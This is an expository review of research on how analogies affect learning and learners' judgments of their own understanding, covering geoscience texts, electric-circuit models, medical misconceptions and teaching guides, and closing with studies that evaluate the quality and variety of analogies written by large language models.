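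Wilson and Marsh found that people's ratings of their own understanding fell further when they thought their explanation was less complete. But perceived completeness correlated only .33 with the number of parts and causal links that independent coders counted. People may judge completeness partly by how much they managed to write. If so, an expert account could restore their confidence simply by being longer than theirs.

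This is an extrapolation, since the geology students did not read about devices or try to explain anything themselves. Researchers could test it by having people explain the zipper again after reading the expert account. If people are right about how much they have learned, their second explanation should be nearly complete. The argument also applies to explanations without analogies, so removing the salad dressing analogy from a tutor's answer would not by itself make a learner's "yes, I understand" trustworthy.

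### Knowing which topics need more work

Students' average confidence can stay the same while they lose track of which topics they have understood. Wiley and colleagues tested for this effect in three experiments, using much fuller analogies than those in the geology textbook. One text explained that air over the Pacific moves from high pressure in the east to low pressure in the west. The version with an analogy asked readers to imagine letting air out of a balloon, and explained that it escapes because the pressure is higher inside. It then asked them to imagine that air pushing a sheet of paper, as the wind pushes the surface water.

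One question was where a bulge of warm water will form. The text doesn't give the answer in a single sentence, so the reader has to work out that winds blow towards low pressure and drag warm surface water with them, making the water pile up where the pressure is low. Someone can feel completely familiar with balloons without having made that connection.

In the first experiment, 83 students read five texts and predicted their test score out of five after each one. After taking the tests, they wrote down what they had based their predictions on. Coders who didn't know which texts a student had read sorted the answers into those that used surface cues, such as interest, ease or memory, and those that used cues from the student's own mental model, such as "I mentally tried to explain the main ideas".

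The analogies in that experiment had not improved scores overall, so the researchers revised the materials. They spread each analogy through its text instead of keeping it in one block. They also dropped the text on the atom, because its solar system analogy was the only one that had not seemed to help. In the second experiment, with 98 students and six texts, students who read analogies averaged about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 2.2 for those who did not.

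The table gives average relative accuracy in both experiments.

| What students based their judgments on | Experiment | Without analogies | With analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface cues | First | .20 | −.13 |
| Surface cues | Second | .19 | −.12 |
| Their own mental model | First | .19 | .36 |
| Their own mental model | Second | .21 | .35 |

Among students who relied on surface cues, judgments of their own understanding predicted their scores less well when the texts had analogies, even in the second experiment, where the analogies raised scores. An analogy can therefore teach people something and still leave them worse at telling what they have learned. Average judgments hardly differed between the groups, so a study that measured only overconfidence would have missed this effect.

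Wiley and colleagues suggest that each student is more familiar with some analogy sources than with others. Two of their texts compared the eye to a camera and the circulation of blood to a city's plumbing. A student who knows cameras well but has never thought about plumbing will feel surer about vision than about circulation, regardless of what they learned about either. Another student will have the opposite bias. These biases cancel out in the group's average, but each student's own ranking of the topics is still wrong.

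The two negative figures suggest that these students' confidence was almost no guide to which topics they knew. Wiley and colleagues say the figures mean readers did worst on the topics they thought they had understood best, which is a little too strong because both figures are within two standard errors of zero. For students using surface cues, the difference between reading with and without analogies was statistically significant only in the second experiment.

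The right-hand column is also easier to explain than the one beside it. If judging by one's own mental model is generally better, it should also have helped students who read no analogies, but it made no difference to them. Perhaps an analogy gives readers who test themselves something specific to check, such as whether they can say what the sheet of paper stands for. However, each group had only 14 to 33 students, and students' own approach to the task determined their group, so those who tried to explain the ideas may have differed in other ways.

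The third experiment dealt with that problem by randomly assigning 100 students to two groups, both of which read texts with analogies. The researchers told the first group to consider whether they could answer questions about how and why a process happens, for instance by explaining it to a friend, and the second to consider whether the text was easy, interesting, familiar or memorable. Relative accuracy was .34 in the first group and .06 in the second.

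The comparison seems fair even though some students were told to use poor cues, because those students did about as badly as students normally do with these texts. In the second experiment, when no one told students which cues to use, those who read analogies averaged about .06 across both types of cue.

More seriously, the result depends on the measure. Wiley and colleagues used the ordinary correlation as their main measure. The difference was not statistically significant on gamma, the rank measure (.18 against .07), or on another measure similar to gamma. Wiley and colleagues reasonably argue for the ordinary correlation because gamma discards information when scores run from 0 to 5. Still, all three measures had agreed in the first two experiments, so the benefit of the prompt is less certain than .34 against .06 suggests. And because nobody received the prompt without analogies, the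 experiment can't show whether the analogies contributed to that benefit.

Even a student who tries to explain a topic may explain the analogy instead. One text compared global warming to a parked car heating up in the sun, and Wiley and colleagues suspected that some students were checking whether they understood the car rather than the climate. In the third experiment, they therefore gave everyone a practice text that compared digestion to a recycling centre, followed by questions about digestion only. When a tutor asks "Could you explain that to a friend?" after an analogy, the learner may likewise be imagining an explanation of the car.

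### Bare and elaborated analogies

Most analogies that students meet don't spell out how the source corresponds to the target. Griffin and colleagues cite a count of 874 analogies in seven widely used geoscience textbooks and online resources, 81% of which had no such mapping. In *Getting the Most out of Analogies in the Geoscience Classroom*, LaDue and Rhoades (2026) use a newer sample of 550 analogies from printed textbooks, open-source textbooks and lab manuals. They call an analogy simple if it typically has one correspondence, as when a textbook compares light continental crust to a life preserver, and enriched if it has two or more. One enriched analogy compares using earthquake waves to image the Earth's interior with a CT scan, in which many rays pass through a body at different angles and together produce a picture. Lab manuals had more enriched analogies than the textbooks did.

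An analogy can do harm even when it is mapped in detail. In *Reading an Analogy Can Cause the Illusion of Comprehension*, Wiley and Jaeger (2015) found that analogies could make sixth-grade pupils worse at judging their own understanding of the causes of climate change. According to Griffin and colleagues, the pupils were overconfident mostly because they understood less. They report no general rise in the pupils' judgments of their understanding, although the paper's title suggests that reading the analogy made them feel surer. The pupils had a single analogy with a detailed mapping, and apparently didn't notice that it had not helped.

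The project's 2026 results are more favourable to elaborated analogies. In a poster with the same title as the project, Wiley, Griffin and colleagues report that simple analogies inflate students' judgments of their understanding without improving it, whereas elaborated analogies with images improve both understanding and students' ability to judge it. One of their texts compares a continental glacier spreading outwards with honey on a plate. The elaborated version adds that the honey is too weak to build up into a narrow column, so it flows sideways in every direction. This gives students the cause they need to explain why the ice spreads too.

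The role of the images is less clear. LaDue and Rhoades, citing another poster from the project, say that enriched analogies improve understanding "but added images don't help". The evidence is therefore stronger for working out the comparison in words than for illustrating it. LaDue and Rhoades also report that simple analogies raise novices' judgments even when the analogies make no sense. If that result holds up, the extra confidence can't come from learning through the comparison, since a nonsensical comparison gives novices nothing to learn.

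Wiley and colleagues describe an earlier study in which students with weak spatial skills understood the El Niño weather pattern better when an analogy ran through the whole text. Students with strong spatial skills did better with no analogy, possibly because they could build a mental model without help.

### Why the results differ

These studies disagree about whether analogies raise confidence, but they did not all ask students to judge the same thing.

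| Study | What students judged | Analogies | Effect on judgments | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griffin, Jaeger and colleagues | Single sentences | Bare | Higher | No test |
| Griffin and colleagues, first experiment | One or two sentences | Bare | Higher | No test |
| Griffin and colleagues, second experiment | Texts of about 1,000 words | Bare | None | None overall, lower on two topics |
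| Wiley and colleagues, first experiment | Texts of about 550 words, plus analogies | Mapped | None | None |
| Wiley and colleagues, second experiment | Similar texts | Mapped | None | Higher |
| Wiley, Griffin and colleagues, 2026 poster | Texts of about 1,000 words | Bare | Higher | None |

In studies up to 2025, analogies raised judgments of single sentences but not of whole texts. The 2026 poster complicates this, because its texts were about as long as those in the second geology experiment and students again predicted their scores out of five. Some students in the newer work read analogies on only some of the topics, which might explain the difference if they noticed the analogies more when other texts lacked them, but that is a guess. The effect on single sentences is well supported, but it is still uncertain whether analogies also raise judgments of whole texts.

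Adding a mapping to an analogy seems to affect learning more than confidence. In the second experiment by Wiley and colleagues, analogies with mappings raised scores while judgments stayed about the same, which is a good outcome for limiting overconfidence. But students who relied on surface cues still couldn't tell which topics they had understood. A mapping can supply missing knowledge without changing the cues learners use to judge what they know.

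Findings also conflict on how much good cues help. *Understanding the Effects of Simple Analogies on Comprehension and Metacomprehension in Geoscience*, a poster from April 2026, reports that simple analogies harmed both understanding and the accuracy of judgments among undergraduates in an introductory geoscience lab. Students did better if they judged by their own grasp of the material, especially when the texts had no analogies. In the 2018 experiments, judging this way helped only when the texts had analogies. The mapping may account for the difference. A reader who has followed the balloon analogy step by step has an explanation to check, but one who has seen only "like honey on a plate" might mistake the comparison for an explanation. Testing this would require bare and mapped versions of the same analogies in one experiment.

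Some of the disagreement comes from the measures. As *Metacognitive effects of instructional visuals* points out, the gap between judgments and scores depends partly on how hard the test is. With easier questions, the geology students' overconfidence would probably have been lower than 1.19 out of five, even if they had read and judged the texts in the same way. Relative accuracy doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores, and it is the only measure with clear evidence of harm from well-made analogies.

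Textbook authors or researchers wrote the analogies in all of these experiments, and none involved an AI tutor. The experiments also come from one network of researchers, and most participants were American undergraduates. The finding that simple analogies raise confidence in single sentences has appeared in two separate samples, but other research groups have yet to test it with other subjects and learners.

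The researchers also plan to ask students which topics they would choose to restudy. Some students will first sketch the geological process, or take a short online tutorial that teaches them to map an analogy and warns that a familiar source can inflate their confidence. So far, the harm to studying has been inferred from ratings and test scores, and the experiments have not yet shown students skipping a topic they needed to revise because an analogy made it feel familiar.

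## How an analogy can leave a wrong mental model

A learner can follow a good analogy correctly and still end up with a false idea. Gray and Holyoak (2021) discuss a classroom analogy between a cell and a restaurant kitchen. The cooks stand for ribosomes, and the dishes stand for the proteins that ribosomes build. Nothing in the kitchen corresponds to the processes that control which genes are active, so a learner who knows only the kitchen has no way to think about them. Another learner may wrongly carry over a feature of the kitchen to the cell, such as a head chef who decides what everyone makes.

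Most of the research in this section is about analogies that teachers, textbook authors or researchers chose, and none of it involved AI tutors. Some of it is about how students think about electricity, whether or not anyone has given them an analogy.

### Water and crowds in an electric circuit

People who say that electricity "flows" may be reasoning from what they know about water, or they may just be borrowing the word. Gentner and Gentner (1983) tested which was true in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, using questions that nobody could answer just by swapping one vocabulary for another.

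Their questions start from a circuit with one battery and one resistor. The battery supplies a push, called voltage (V), and the resistor hinders the movement of charge with resistance R. The current (I) is the amount of charge that passes a point each second, and by Ohm's law it equals V/R. Students had to say what happens to the current when the circuit has two identical batteries or two identical resistors, either in series (one after the other) or in parallel (side by side).

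One familiar model compares the battery to a tank of water and the resistor to a narrow section of pipe. Another compares the current to a crowd and the resistor to a gate.

| Circuit | Actual current | Thinking of water | Thinking of a crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two batteries in series | 2V/R, double | One tank on top of another doubles the height of the water, so the flow doubles | More push, so more people get through |
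| Two batteries in parallel | V/R, unchanged | Tanks side by side hold more water but no higher, so the flow stays the same | No obvious counterpart, so the answer is unclear |
| Two resistors in series | V/2R, half | Two narrow sections, so less flow | Two gates in a row, so fewer people get through |
| Two resistors in parallel | 2V/R, double | Two obstacles, so less flow (wrong) | Two gates side by side, so twice as many people get through |

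The wrong answer in the last row contradicts how water behaves, since two narrow pipes side by side let through more water than one at the same pressure. But people who think of water tend to picture a resistor as an obstruction, so they expect two to reduce the flow more than one, while people who think of a crowd picture an opening. One person Gentner and Gentner interviewed thought of pipes and predicted less current through parallel resistors. When the interviewer suggested a crowd instead, the same person quickly worked out that two gates would let twice as many people through.

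In the first experiment, 36 high school and college students who knew little physics answered the four questions and then reported what they had pictured. Gentner and Gentner analysed only those who had used the same model throughout, and excluded people who had pictured water but did not answer two questions about water correctly. This left seven people who used water and eight who used crowds. As predicted, the water group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the crowd group did better on resistors. Gentner and Gentner report this pattern as statistically significant, but their F value of 4.53 is slightly below the usual threshold of 4.67 for a sample of this size. The students also chose their own models, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

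The second experiment avoided that problem by teaching 18 students one of three models. Two used water, driven by either a raised reservoir or a pump. In the third, mice ran through gates while a loudspeaker broadcast shouts of encouragement. For parallel resistors, 93% of answers in the mouse group put the current at or above its level with one resistor, compared with 63% in the two water groups. This scoring was generous because it accepted "equal", which is wrong. When students marked the current on a scale and only "greater" counted, the figures were 71% for mice, 50% for the pump and 40% for the reservoir, and the differences were not significant.

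The reservoir group was expected to see most easily that two parallel batteries give the same voltage as one, but they gave that answer only 40% of the time, compared with 64% for the mouse group. This seems to be because the students did not understand reservoirs. When asked about the flow from tanks, pumps or loudspeakers combined in series and in parallel, the three groups got between 32% and 42% right.

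Later interviews revealed a more basic mistake. Many people, including some with a college education, think that water leaves its source strongly and weakens as it moves through the pipes. But when water flows steadily through a single loop, the same amount passes every point each second. People make the same mistake about electric current, expecting it to weaken around the circuit. In the second experiment, nobody in the mouse or pump group marked the current as constant around a series circuit, although 40% of the reservoir group's answers did.

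Explaining how electricity differs from water would not correct this mistake, because the learner is wrong about water too. Psychology in Action's *Analogy-Based Learning in the Classroom* describes a 2010 study that supports checking what learners know about the source of an analogy. Braasch and Goldman had people write essays about a weather phenomenon after reading a text with or without an analogy to air pressure. Those who read the analogy and already knew more about air pressure made fewer incorrect statements than those who knew less or had read the text without the analogy.

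### Thinking of current as a substance

The psychologists Michelene Chi and James Slotta think misunderstandings of electric current start earlier, when people mistake what kind of thing it is. Novices treat current as a kind of matter. A typical novice says that current comes down the wire and the first bulb uses most of it up. Chi and Slotta instead class current as a process in which free electrons all around the circuit drift at once. When Slotta, Chi and Joram compared ninth graders with people who had physics degrees, the ninth graders strongly tended to describe physics concepts as material substances, while the experts did not.

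In *The Case for Dynamic Models of Learners' Ontologies in Physics*, Gupta, Hammer and Redish (2008) quote Chi and Slotta's objection to the water analogy, which is that a student who thinks of current as a liquid may also give it other properties of liquids, such as taking up space. Chi and Slotta believe students cannot gradually refine their idea of a substance into an idea of a process, so they advise teachers to avoid any language or analogy that encourages the idea of a substance.

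Slotta and Chi (1996), in *Understanding Constraint-Based Processes*, tried teaching the idea of a process before teaching electricity. Their participants were 22 undergraduates who had taken no university science. One group spent about two hours on a computer lesson about expanding air and diffusing liquids, which never mentioned electricity. They learned that such processes have no simple chain of cause and effect, result from many small independent events, and continue even at equilibrium. The other group read an ordinary text on gases and fluids. Everyone then studied the same textbook material on electricity.

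Scores on eight circuit problems rose by 29% in the trained group and 8% in the other. Students in the trained group also largely stopped describing current as a substance, especially those who had done well on a test of the computer lesson. This is encouraging for such a short lesson, but it provides little evidence about the water analogy, because Slotta and Chi had removed that analogy from the textbook material for both groups.

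Gupta and colleagues doubt that experts avoid thinking in terms of substances. Slotta and Chi had inferred what people think current is from the words they use about it, so Gupta and colleagues applied the same method to physicists. One physicist, lecturing to others, described taking a bubble of magnetic field, squashing it and letting it go. Experts in Slotta and Chi's own interviews talked about energy that a stove pumps out. Physicists also use the same equation for the spread of heat and the spread of particles in a fluid. Gupta and colleagues conclude that part of expertise is switching between thinking in terms of substances and processes as the problem requires, and that forbidding either would take away ideas that students need.

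But beginners may not know, as physicists do, when to stop treating a magnetic field as a bubble. In *Substance-based and sequential reasoning about current*, Bauman, Huỳnh and Robertson (2024) looked for the supposed harm in 417 written answers from students in introductory physics courses at five American colleges and universities. The question showed a circuit with four identical bulbs. All the current passes through bulb A, divides equally between B and C, and rejoins before passing through D. Opening a switch then cuts off C.

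A and D start out equally bright. Opening the switch raises the total resistance from 2.5 to 3 times that of one bulb, so the battery drives less current and A and D dim. B gets brighter because it no longer shares the current with C. Students who think that bulbs use up current should expect D to be dimmer than A. Students who think that a battery always supplies the same current should expect A's brightness to stay the same when the switch opens.

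Of the 359 answers that used ideas about current, 72% described it as a physical thing with an amount, for instance by saying that it splits and rejoins. Only three suggested that bulbs use it up. Among answers that described current as a substance or traced it step by step round the circuit, 55% did not mention that the total current falls when the switch opens, compared with 56% of the rest.

These students may have been less likely than most to make the classic mistakes. They answered during or after lessons on circuits, and about half of them were explaining a ranking of the bulbs that the researchers had supplied. Bauman and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar question, in which roughly one answer in six included the claim that the bulbs used up the current. Failing to mention a change in the current is also weak evidence that a student thinks it stays constant.

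The study gives good reason not to treat "current flows" as a misconception. One student traced the current through A, B, C and D in order, but also knew that C would go out when the switch opened, even though the switch came after C on that route. A stream of water would have lit C before the switch could stop it. The student kept the useful part of the idea that current is a substance and dropped the rest. A tutor can let learners talk about flow and ask whether as much current leaves a bulb as enters it, which tests for the mistaken belief that bulbs use up current.

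### Medical students and the failing heart

More teaching does not always remove the errors that an analogy encourages. *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988) describes misconceptions common among medical students who had already taken the relevant courses. It argues that an analogy that helps beginners can later hinder their learning, because students tend to reduce the subject to what the analogy covered.

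One of their examples compares a muscle fibre to a rowing crew. Inside the fibre, tiny arms called cross-bridges reach from one filament to its neighbour, pull, let go and take hold again further along. Oars illustrate the arms and their repeated movement well. But a crew rows in time, whereas cross-bridges pull at different moments, and the strength of a contraction depends on how many are pulling at once. Oars can also get tangled, which wrongly suggests that a muscle might lose force because its cross-bridges have tangled.

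A more serious error concerned heart failure. As a single fibre of skeletal muscle is stretched, the tension it can produce rises, levels off and then falls. The heart's output also rises and then levels off as the volume of blood in it increases. Students often assumed that output must then fall too, as did some doctors and textbooks, and concluded that a heart fails because blood has overstretched it. According to Spiro and colleagues, the fibres in a living heart cannot be stretched that far. The heart weakens because the processes that activate its muscle break down, and it enlarges in response, so the students had mistaken an effect of heart failure for its cause.

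Nobody had taught the students this analogy, yet they showed no sign of doubting it. Spiro and colleagues suggest several reasons why it was convincing. The two graphs have similar shapes, both cases involve something called muscle, and it seems natural that a whole heart should behave like its fibres. The students had also already learned why an overstretched fibre weakens, so they could reuse that explanation for the heart. An enlarged heart is a well-known sign of heart failure, which seemed to confirm the explanation. With so many apparent reasons to believe it, the students were unlikely to look for another.

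Spiro and colleagues identify eight ways in which analogies mislead.

| What goes wrong | Example | Students' error |
|---|---|---|
| A prominent feature of the source has misleading consequences | Household pipes are rigid | They know that blood vessels stretch, but still explain all opposition to blood flow as if the vessels were pipes |
| The source lacks something important | Water reaches a tap at constant pressure | They leave out the pressure that comes from the heart speeding up the blood at each beat |
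| The source has something that the target lacks | An overstretched muscle fibre loses tension | They expect the output of an overfilled heart to fall in the same way |
| A less noticeable feature differs | Skeletal muscle always works at full activation | They overlook changes in the activation of heart muscle |
| The source looks right but works differently | A failing heart resembles a saggy balloon | They think that stretching made the heart fail |
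| The comparison has the wrong level of detail | Connected soap bubbles stand for air sacs in the lungs | They don't see why small sacs don't empty into large ones, because the reason lies in the fluid lining |
| A technical term has an everyday meaning | "Compliance" means the stretchiness of a vessel | They imagine vessels surrendering to the blood or obeying the nerves |
| A loose description has the wrong associations | Blood "pools" in the veins | They imagine that it has left the circulation for a while |

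The last two depend more on wording than on a deliberate comparison, and Spiro and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete. They drew the examples from studies that explored students' knowledge with open-ended questions, though most of those studies had other aims. They don't report how many students made each error, and no comparison group learned the same material without the analogies. The chapter is therefore good evidence that these errors occur, but weaker evidence that the analogies caused them.

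### Using several analogies

Spiro and colleagues recommend adding more analogies, each correcting something an earlier one got wrong or left out. For muscle, they start with the rowing crew and then change it to two crews facing each other in one boat, because cross-bridges pull towards the middle. They then add a turnbuckle, a device with a threaded sleeve that draws two rods together, because oars slip through water but cross-bridges hold on to a filament and pull it. The rods move inwards without getting shorter, and they can only go so far.

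The turnbuckle does little to explain how far a muscle can stretch, so they use Chinese finger cuffs, a woven tube that narrows when pulled and then stops stretching. Finally, they turn the boat into a galley where someone calls out which rowers should pull, to show that only some cross-bridges act at any moment.

The learner needs to keep most of these analogies because each leaves out something that another shows. The turnbuckle and the finger cuffs, for example, have no counterpart to the rowers and their oars. Spiro and colleagues suggest combining the analogies in a single mental picture or computer display. For a question about stretching, it would emphasize the finger cuffs over the turnbuckle.

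This approach deals with the specific errors, but it gives the learner more to remember and more sources to misunderstand. When they wrote, Spiro and colleagues had not finished any formal tests of the combined picture and relied on informal experience. Research on comparing cases lends only limited support. In most of those experiments, learners looked for what two cases had in common, but here each analogy is useful because it differs from the one before. Shute (1996) adds that the dangers Spiro and colleagues describe may apply more to complex knowledge than to simple concepts. Replacing the pipes with a crowd was enough to help one of Gentner and Gentner's interviewees with parallel resistors.

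### Bridging analogies

Sometimes learners understand the source but don't accept that the target is like it. Physics teachers meet this problem when they say that a table pushes up on a book. Brown and Clement interviewed 21 high school students who had not studied physics, and 14 initially denied that the table exerts any upward force. Most people accept that a compressed spring pushes back against a hand. But a student can agree about the spring and still say that a table is different because it just gets in the way.

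A bridging analogy is an intermediate case that makes the comparison easier to accept. Brown's *Facilitating conceptual change using analogies and explanatory models* describes a sequence that starts with a hand pressing on a spring, moves to a book on a flexible table, and ends with a book on a solid table. The flexible table visibly bends like a spring. Once students accept that it pushes back, they can consider whether a solid table also bends, by an amount too small to see. This bending gives them a mechanism for the upward force on the book.

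There is some encouraging classroom evidence for bridging. In lessons on forces from stationary objects, friction and Newton's third law, students taught with bridging analogies improved much more from pre-test to post-test than comparison students did. The lessons also included class discussions about whether each analogy was valid, so the gains can't be credited to the intermediate examples alone. The discussions may have been just as important, because they let students who didn't believe the comparison say why.

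Bridging would not have helped the medical students, because they accepted a false analogy too easily. It also does little for someone who thinks that water weakens as it travels round a loop of pipe, because that person first needs to understand better how water flows through the loop.

### Teaching guides that include an analogy's limits

Science educators have written procedures to help teachers avoid several of these problems at once. The educational psychologist Shawn Glynn's Teaching-With-Analogies model has six steps. The teacher introduces the target, reminds students of the source, identifies the relevant features of both, maps the similarities, points out where the analogy breaks down, and draws conclusions about the target.

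For electric current, the teacher might introduce the circuit and then ask what students know about water in a closed loop of pipe. The teacher might discover that some of them think the flow weakens. The teacher would then match the pump to the battery and the narrow section to the resistor, and explain that more pressure produces more flow just as more voltage produces more current. The teacher could also mention that the analogy fails when the loop is cut, because water spills out of a cut pipe but cutting the wire in a simple circuit stops the current. Finally, students would state what they had learned about circuits without referring to water.

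The Focus-Action-Reflection guide, by David Treagust and other science educators, also covers what teachers do before and after the lesson. In the focus stage, the teacher considers why the concept is difficult, what students already know about it, and whether they know the source. In the action stage, the class discusses how the source and target are alike and how they differ. In the reflection stage, the teacher considers whether the analogy was clear and useful, and what to change next time.

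Both guides grew out of work with teachers and teaching materials, and much of the classroom evidence for them comes from case studies. Case studies can show that teachers are able to use a procedure and that students give good explanations afterwards, but not which step made the difference. This matters especially for the step about limits, because a lesson that follows either guide also gives students a mapping, which may help by itself.

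### Whether a warning is enough

Spiro and colleagues say that students held on to oversimplified ideas even when teachers and textbooks had explicitly described an analogy's shortcomings, and they doubt that even very detailed warnings would be enough. Their evidence shows that a warning can fail. It doesn't show whether warnings reduce errors, because it includes no comparison with similar students who were not warned and might have done worse.

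The blood vessel example gives a better reason for doubt. The students already knew that arteries are more flexible than household pipes, but they didn't understand how flexibility affects blood flow. In a rigid pipe with steady pressure, flow is opposed mainly by the narrowness of the pipe. In a blood vessel, it is also opposed by the stretching of the walls and the need to accelerate the blood at each beat. The students had usually been taught all of this. But when they thought about stretching, they said it affected flow by making the vessel wider or narrower, which is how someone would think about pipes.

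Students who hear a warning such as "blood vessels aren't rigid" learn that part of the pipe analogy is wrong, but not what to replace it with. It would be more useful to explain what stretching does, and then ask a question that students can't answer correctly by thinking about pipes. Similarly, a teacher who says that electricity isn't really water should explain what is different, such as what happens when someone cuts a wire, and have students use that difference to make a prediction.

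This is a reasonable inference from how the errors arise, but it needs a direct test. Researchers could teach all learners the same analogy, then give one group nothing more, another only a warning, a third a warning with the correct explanation, and a fourth a second analogy. Questions about where the original analogy stops holding would show which groups still reasoned from the source. Some questions should come weeks later, since Spiro and colleagues say that students forget the qualifications over time but remember the core of the analogy.

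### When a simplified model is a good first step

All of these analogies leave something out, but teachers need a starting point. Gray and Holyoak make this point about the kitchen analogy, which they consider useful despite its flaws. Spiro and colleagues also accept that too much complexity too early can confuse people. They don't object to simple analogies for straightforward material, for beginners who won't study the subject further, or where the missing details don't matter.

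Physicists use simplified models throughout their careers. Gupta and colleagues quote a textbook on plasmas, or ionised gases, which says that a "rather crude model" can explain most of what happens in experiments. This model treats the plasma as a fluid and ignores individual particles. When it fails, physicists follow the particles instead. They know that the fluid model is incomplete and which problems it can't handle.

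Some evidence suggests that people's models of electric current improve with learning. Borges interviewed Brazilian students, teachers, engineers and others who work with electricity, and found four models of current that may form a progression. But interviews with different people can't show that each person moves through the models in turn, or that a simpler model helps anyone reach the next.

Simplification is easiest to defend when later teaching replaces the parts of the model that no longer hold, and the learner knows in the meantime that the model is partial. Both conditions are harder to meet than they sound. The medical students had later lessons, and often warnings, but kept using the pipe analogy to interpret what they learned. Hearing a fuller explanation may not be enough to replace a model, because students have to solve problems where the old model gives the wrong answer. The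 warning "this is only an analogy" is true of every analogy, so a learner can't tell from it when to stop relying on this one.

How much this matters depends on what the learner will do next. Someone who only wants to know why a torch needs two batteries in a row can safely think of one water tank on top of another. A student starting a course on circuits will soon study parallel resistors, and needs to know before then that picturing them as two obstacles gives the wrong answer.

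## What language models' analogies are like and what students learn from them

The analogies in the geology experiments came from published textbooks, so authors and editors had read them before any student did. When a learner asks an AI tutor why magma rises, the model writes a new analogy within seconds, and nobody checks it before the learner reads it. Researchers have begun to study such analogies, mostly by evaluating the analogies themselves or asking students what they thought of them. Only a few studies have tested what students learned.

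### Matching the parts of an analogy

Barakat and Kochmar (2026), in *Teaching Through Analogies*, divide creating an analogy into four stages. A model first finds a source for the target, such as the solar system for the atom. It then works out which parts correspond and writes an explanation, and a judge scores the analogy. Barakat and Kochmar tested twelve models from six developers, mostly on a collection of 400 scientific analogies whose corresponding parts human annotators had already paired.

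The models did fairly well at pairing when they received both lists of parts in random order. The best, Grok-4-Fast, got every pair right in 78% of the analogies. In an earlier study, people scored 86% and GPT-4 scored 62%. An AI tutor has a harder job, because nobody gives it a list of parts. When the models had to supply the parts of the source themselves, even the best two matched the annotators' choices only 47% of the time. Some of the misses were probably reasonable alternatives, since an answer counted only if it was close enough in meaning to the annotators' answer.

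Barakat and Kochmar used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not one of the twelve models, to judge the analogies. It scored each pairing of a target with a source from 1 to 3 on coherence (whether the pairing makes intuitive sense), mapping soundness (whether the parts correspond) and explanatory power (whether it would help someone learn). The averages were 2.46 for coherence, 1.84 for mapping and 1.90 for explanatory power, and every model scored highest on coherence. A typical analogy therefore sounded right, although only some of its parts had a counterpart. This is a problem for learners, who can tell whether a comparison sounds right but would already need to know the target to notice a missing part.

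The scoring rules may partly explain the gap between the scores. A 3 for coherence required one obvious parallel, while a 3 for mapping required several precise ones covering the main components of both sides. Analogies written by people might show the same gap. Some of the pairings were also examples of the concept rather than analogies for it. One model likened gas diffusion to perfume spreading through a room, and another likened a chemical reaction to mixing baking soda and vinegar. Good examples can teach a great deal, but they don't bring in knowledge from a different subject.

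Seven graduate students rated 45 of the pairings to check the judge. Their agreement was 0.38 for coherence and for explanatory power, and 0.34 for mapping, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed more, at 0.48, when they ranked three sources for the same concept by how useful each would be for learning. All seven gave the same ranking for platelets, but there was almost no agreement on whether economics is best compared to a marketplace, a household budget or an ecosystem.

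The model's scores correlated with the students' at 0.51 on average for explanatory power, 0.37 for coherence and 0.34 for mapping. Its rankings correlated with individual students' rankings at between 0.13 and 0.71. Mapping, the quality that matters most for drawing correct inferences, is also the one on which people agree least, both with one another and with the model.

The judge's instructions also show that these scores can miss how students will use an analogy. Of their ten worked examples, the one that gets full marks on every criterion compares an electric circuit to water flowing through pipes. The stated reason is that a learner could use it to make correct predictions about circuits. But in Gentner and Gentner's experiment, people who thought of water tended to get parallel resistors wrong. An expert, or a model with an expert's knowledge, can check that the parts of an analogy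 correspond without knowing how a student will use them, and Barakat and Kochmar tested no students.

### Single relations and repeated ideas

Models are better at analogies that depend on a single relation. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave six models word problems such as "novice is to inexperience as child is to what?" and compared their answers with people's earlier answers. The most common answer to this one was "immaturity" from the models and "youth" from people. Then 390 people rated how similar the two relationships in each completed analogy were, on a scale from 1 to 7. Answers from five of the six models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, were rated higher on average than people's answers.

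The models' advantage over people was only 0.08 to 0.18 points, and it disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers. The models did better mainly because people also gave many uncommon, poor answers. This suggests that a current model rarely writes a very poor word analogy. But explaining why magma rises takes several relations that depend on one another, while a word analogy takes only one.

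Barakat and Kochmar chose their models partly for their low cost, and most were small or old. Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each of their ten models received a sentence or short story and wrote ten analogous sentences about something else. Another model grouped each set of ten by subject. Even when the prompt asked for variety, the ten analogies fell into only about two groups on average. Grok 4.5's analogies were the most varied, with 3.5 groups. For a sentence beginning "Don't judge a person", the models repeatedly wrote about books and quiet rivers.

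The models' analogies tended to score lower for quality when the prompt asked for variety. Models from different companies also produced similar analogies, with an especially large overlap between Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Shen and colleagues used stories and metaphors, so science explanations may turn out differently. If they don't, learners will find it harder to get round the limits of an analogy. For example, someone misled by an analogy with water pipes may ask for another and get one with a garden hose, which has the same limits.

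### Errors in analogies for school science

*Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (Shao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), set in a high school in Shanghai, is the most comprehensive study of AI-written analogies in teaching. The researchers first had GPT-4o write three analogies for each of ten concepts from Chinese physics and biology textbooks. The prompt included the textbook passage and some principles from research on analogy, such as making the relationships on both sides highly similar. Three of the researchers then independently checked the analogies for errors, and only 16 of the 30 were correct.

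| Error | What goes wrong | Share of the 30 analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Object paradox | The familiar objects behave in ways that break physical laws or common sense | 27% |
| Inappropriate analogy | The comparison doesn't match the concept and would cause a misconception | 23% |
| Object confusion | The same object stands for different things at different points | 23% |
| Logical contradiction | The text contradicts itself | 3% |

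The shares add up to more than the 14 faulty analogies because some analogies contained several errors. Object confusion is a straightforward failure of mapping. If a guard stands for an antibody in one sentence and a cell in the next, a learner who reads carefully will be worse off than one who skims.

Shao and colleagues added four principles to the prompt, each aimed at one of these errors. The new set of 30 again had 16 correct analogies. When GPT-4o picked the best of three candidates for each concept, six of the ten picks were correct. These included all five biology analogies. Of the five physics picks, three contained errors, one was correct but relied on imaginary objects, and one was an example instead of an analogy.

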